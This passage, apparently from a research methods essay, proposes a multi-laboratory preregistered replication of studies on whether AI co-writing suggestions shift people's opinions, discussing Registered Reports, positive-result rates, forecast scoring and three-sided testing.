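The researchers should commit to running all the follow-ups regardless of the first result. If laboratories follow up only large first results, most of those results will be inflated by chance, and the effects will seem to fade faster than they do.

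### Review before the results

Reviewers normally read a finished paper and know the results. Two of the illusory truth studies were *Registered Reports*, which are reviewed in two stages (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). Reviewers first assess the question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. Once the data are in, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and drew fair conclusions.

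Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Newer comparisons find smaller gaps in the same direction. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a thesis by O'Mahony (2023), matched articles by journal and period. On average, the 140 Registered Reports at least partly supported 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% for the 241 ordinary papers. In sport and exercise science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 54% for Registered Reports and 79% for ordinary papers across all hypotheses. For first hypotheses alone, the rates were 70%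 and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance because the sample had only ten Registered Reports.

None of these studies assigned the format at random. Researchers may choose it for risky ideas or for replications they expect to fail, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect. This probably explains part of the gap between 44% and 96%, but hardly all of it.

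Preregistration without this review may not be enough. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in the preregistered ones. In parapsychology, by contrast, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found significant results in 16% of preregistered studies and 46.6% of others. If there are no paranormal effects, a 5% test should be significant about 5% of the time, so even the preregistered rate was too high.

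One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy*, a team led by Clayson found 92 published papers from 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports. Only 15 of the 92 fully followed the plan. Some departures are sensible, and Velez and colleagues list six of theirs so readers can judge each one.

### Several laboratories and recorded forecasts

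Five laboratories could each recruit a fifth of the sample and test all 100 issues. At least four should have no author of the original studies, since replications of social priming succeeded only when an original author took part. The original teams could still help write the suggestions and approve the plan, which would make it harder to blame a null result on a badly run test. Each laboratory's estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.05 SD, which is too wide to settle the matter alone but narrow enough to show whether a large effect comes from a single laboratory.

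Before the data arrive, the original researchers, sceptics and some outside forecasters should each record the effect they expect and the probability that it exceeds 0.05 SD. A simple score for the probabilities is

penalty = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the effect exceeds 0.05 SD and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't, someone who said 70% gets a penalty of 0.49 and someone who said 20% gets 0.04. If the result is undecided, nobody gets a score. The forecasts would also stop people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

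### What each result would show

Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which tests whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter. They show that it allows more possible conclusions than an equivalence test without losing statistical power.

With 100 issues and 1,400 people per side, the 90% interval would be about ±0.025 SD. An estimate above 0.075 SD would therefore show that the effect is large enough to matter, and an estimate between −0.025 and 0.025 SD would show that any effect is too small to matter. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, the experiment has about a 95% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.05 SD. If the true effect is close to 0.05 SD, the result will usually be inconclusive.

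In the table, "above 0.05" means the whole 90% interval is above 0.05 SD, and "within ±0.05" means the whole interval is between −0.05 and 0.05 SD.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Display-only effect above 0.05 | Seeing suggestions changes opinions enough to matter, even when nobody can accept them. |
| Display-only effect within ±0.05 but clearly above zero | The effect is real but too small to matter. |
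| Display-only effect within ±0.05, effect of acceptable suggestions above 0.05 | Being able to insert the text accounts for most or all of the effect. |
| Both effects within ±0.05 | If a live model still shifts opinions, the fixed sentences were too weak. If it doesn't, the original co-writing effect has failed to replicate. |
| Display-only effect below −0.05 | Suggestions that people can't accept push them away from the AI's side. |
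| Interval for the display-only effect includes 0.05 or −0.05 | The question is still open, and the researchers need more issues and people. |
| Display-only effect above 0.05, and its difference from the list's effect within ±0.05 | The arguments matter, and showing them at the cursor adds little. |
| Display-only effect above 0.05 for people writing about the issue, within ±0.05 for people writing about something else | The effect depends on what people write, provided that both groups read the suggestions. |
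| Effect on opinions within ±0.05, effect on topics clearly above 2 percentage points | Suggestions change what people write about but not what they think. |
| Average effect within ±0.05, large differences between issues | Suggestions persuade people on some issues and backfire on others. |
| Display-only effect above 0.05 after writing, within ±0.05 after a month | The effect is real, but too little of it lasts to matter. |
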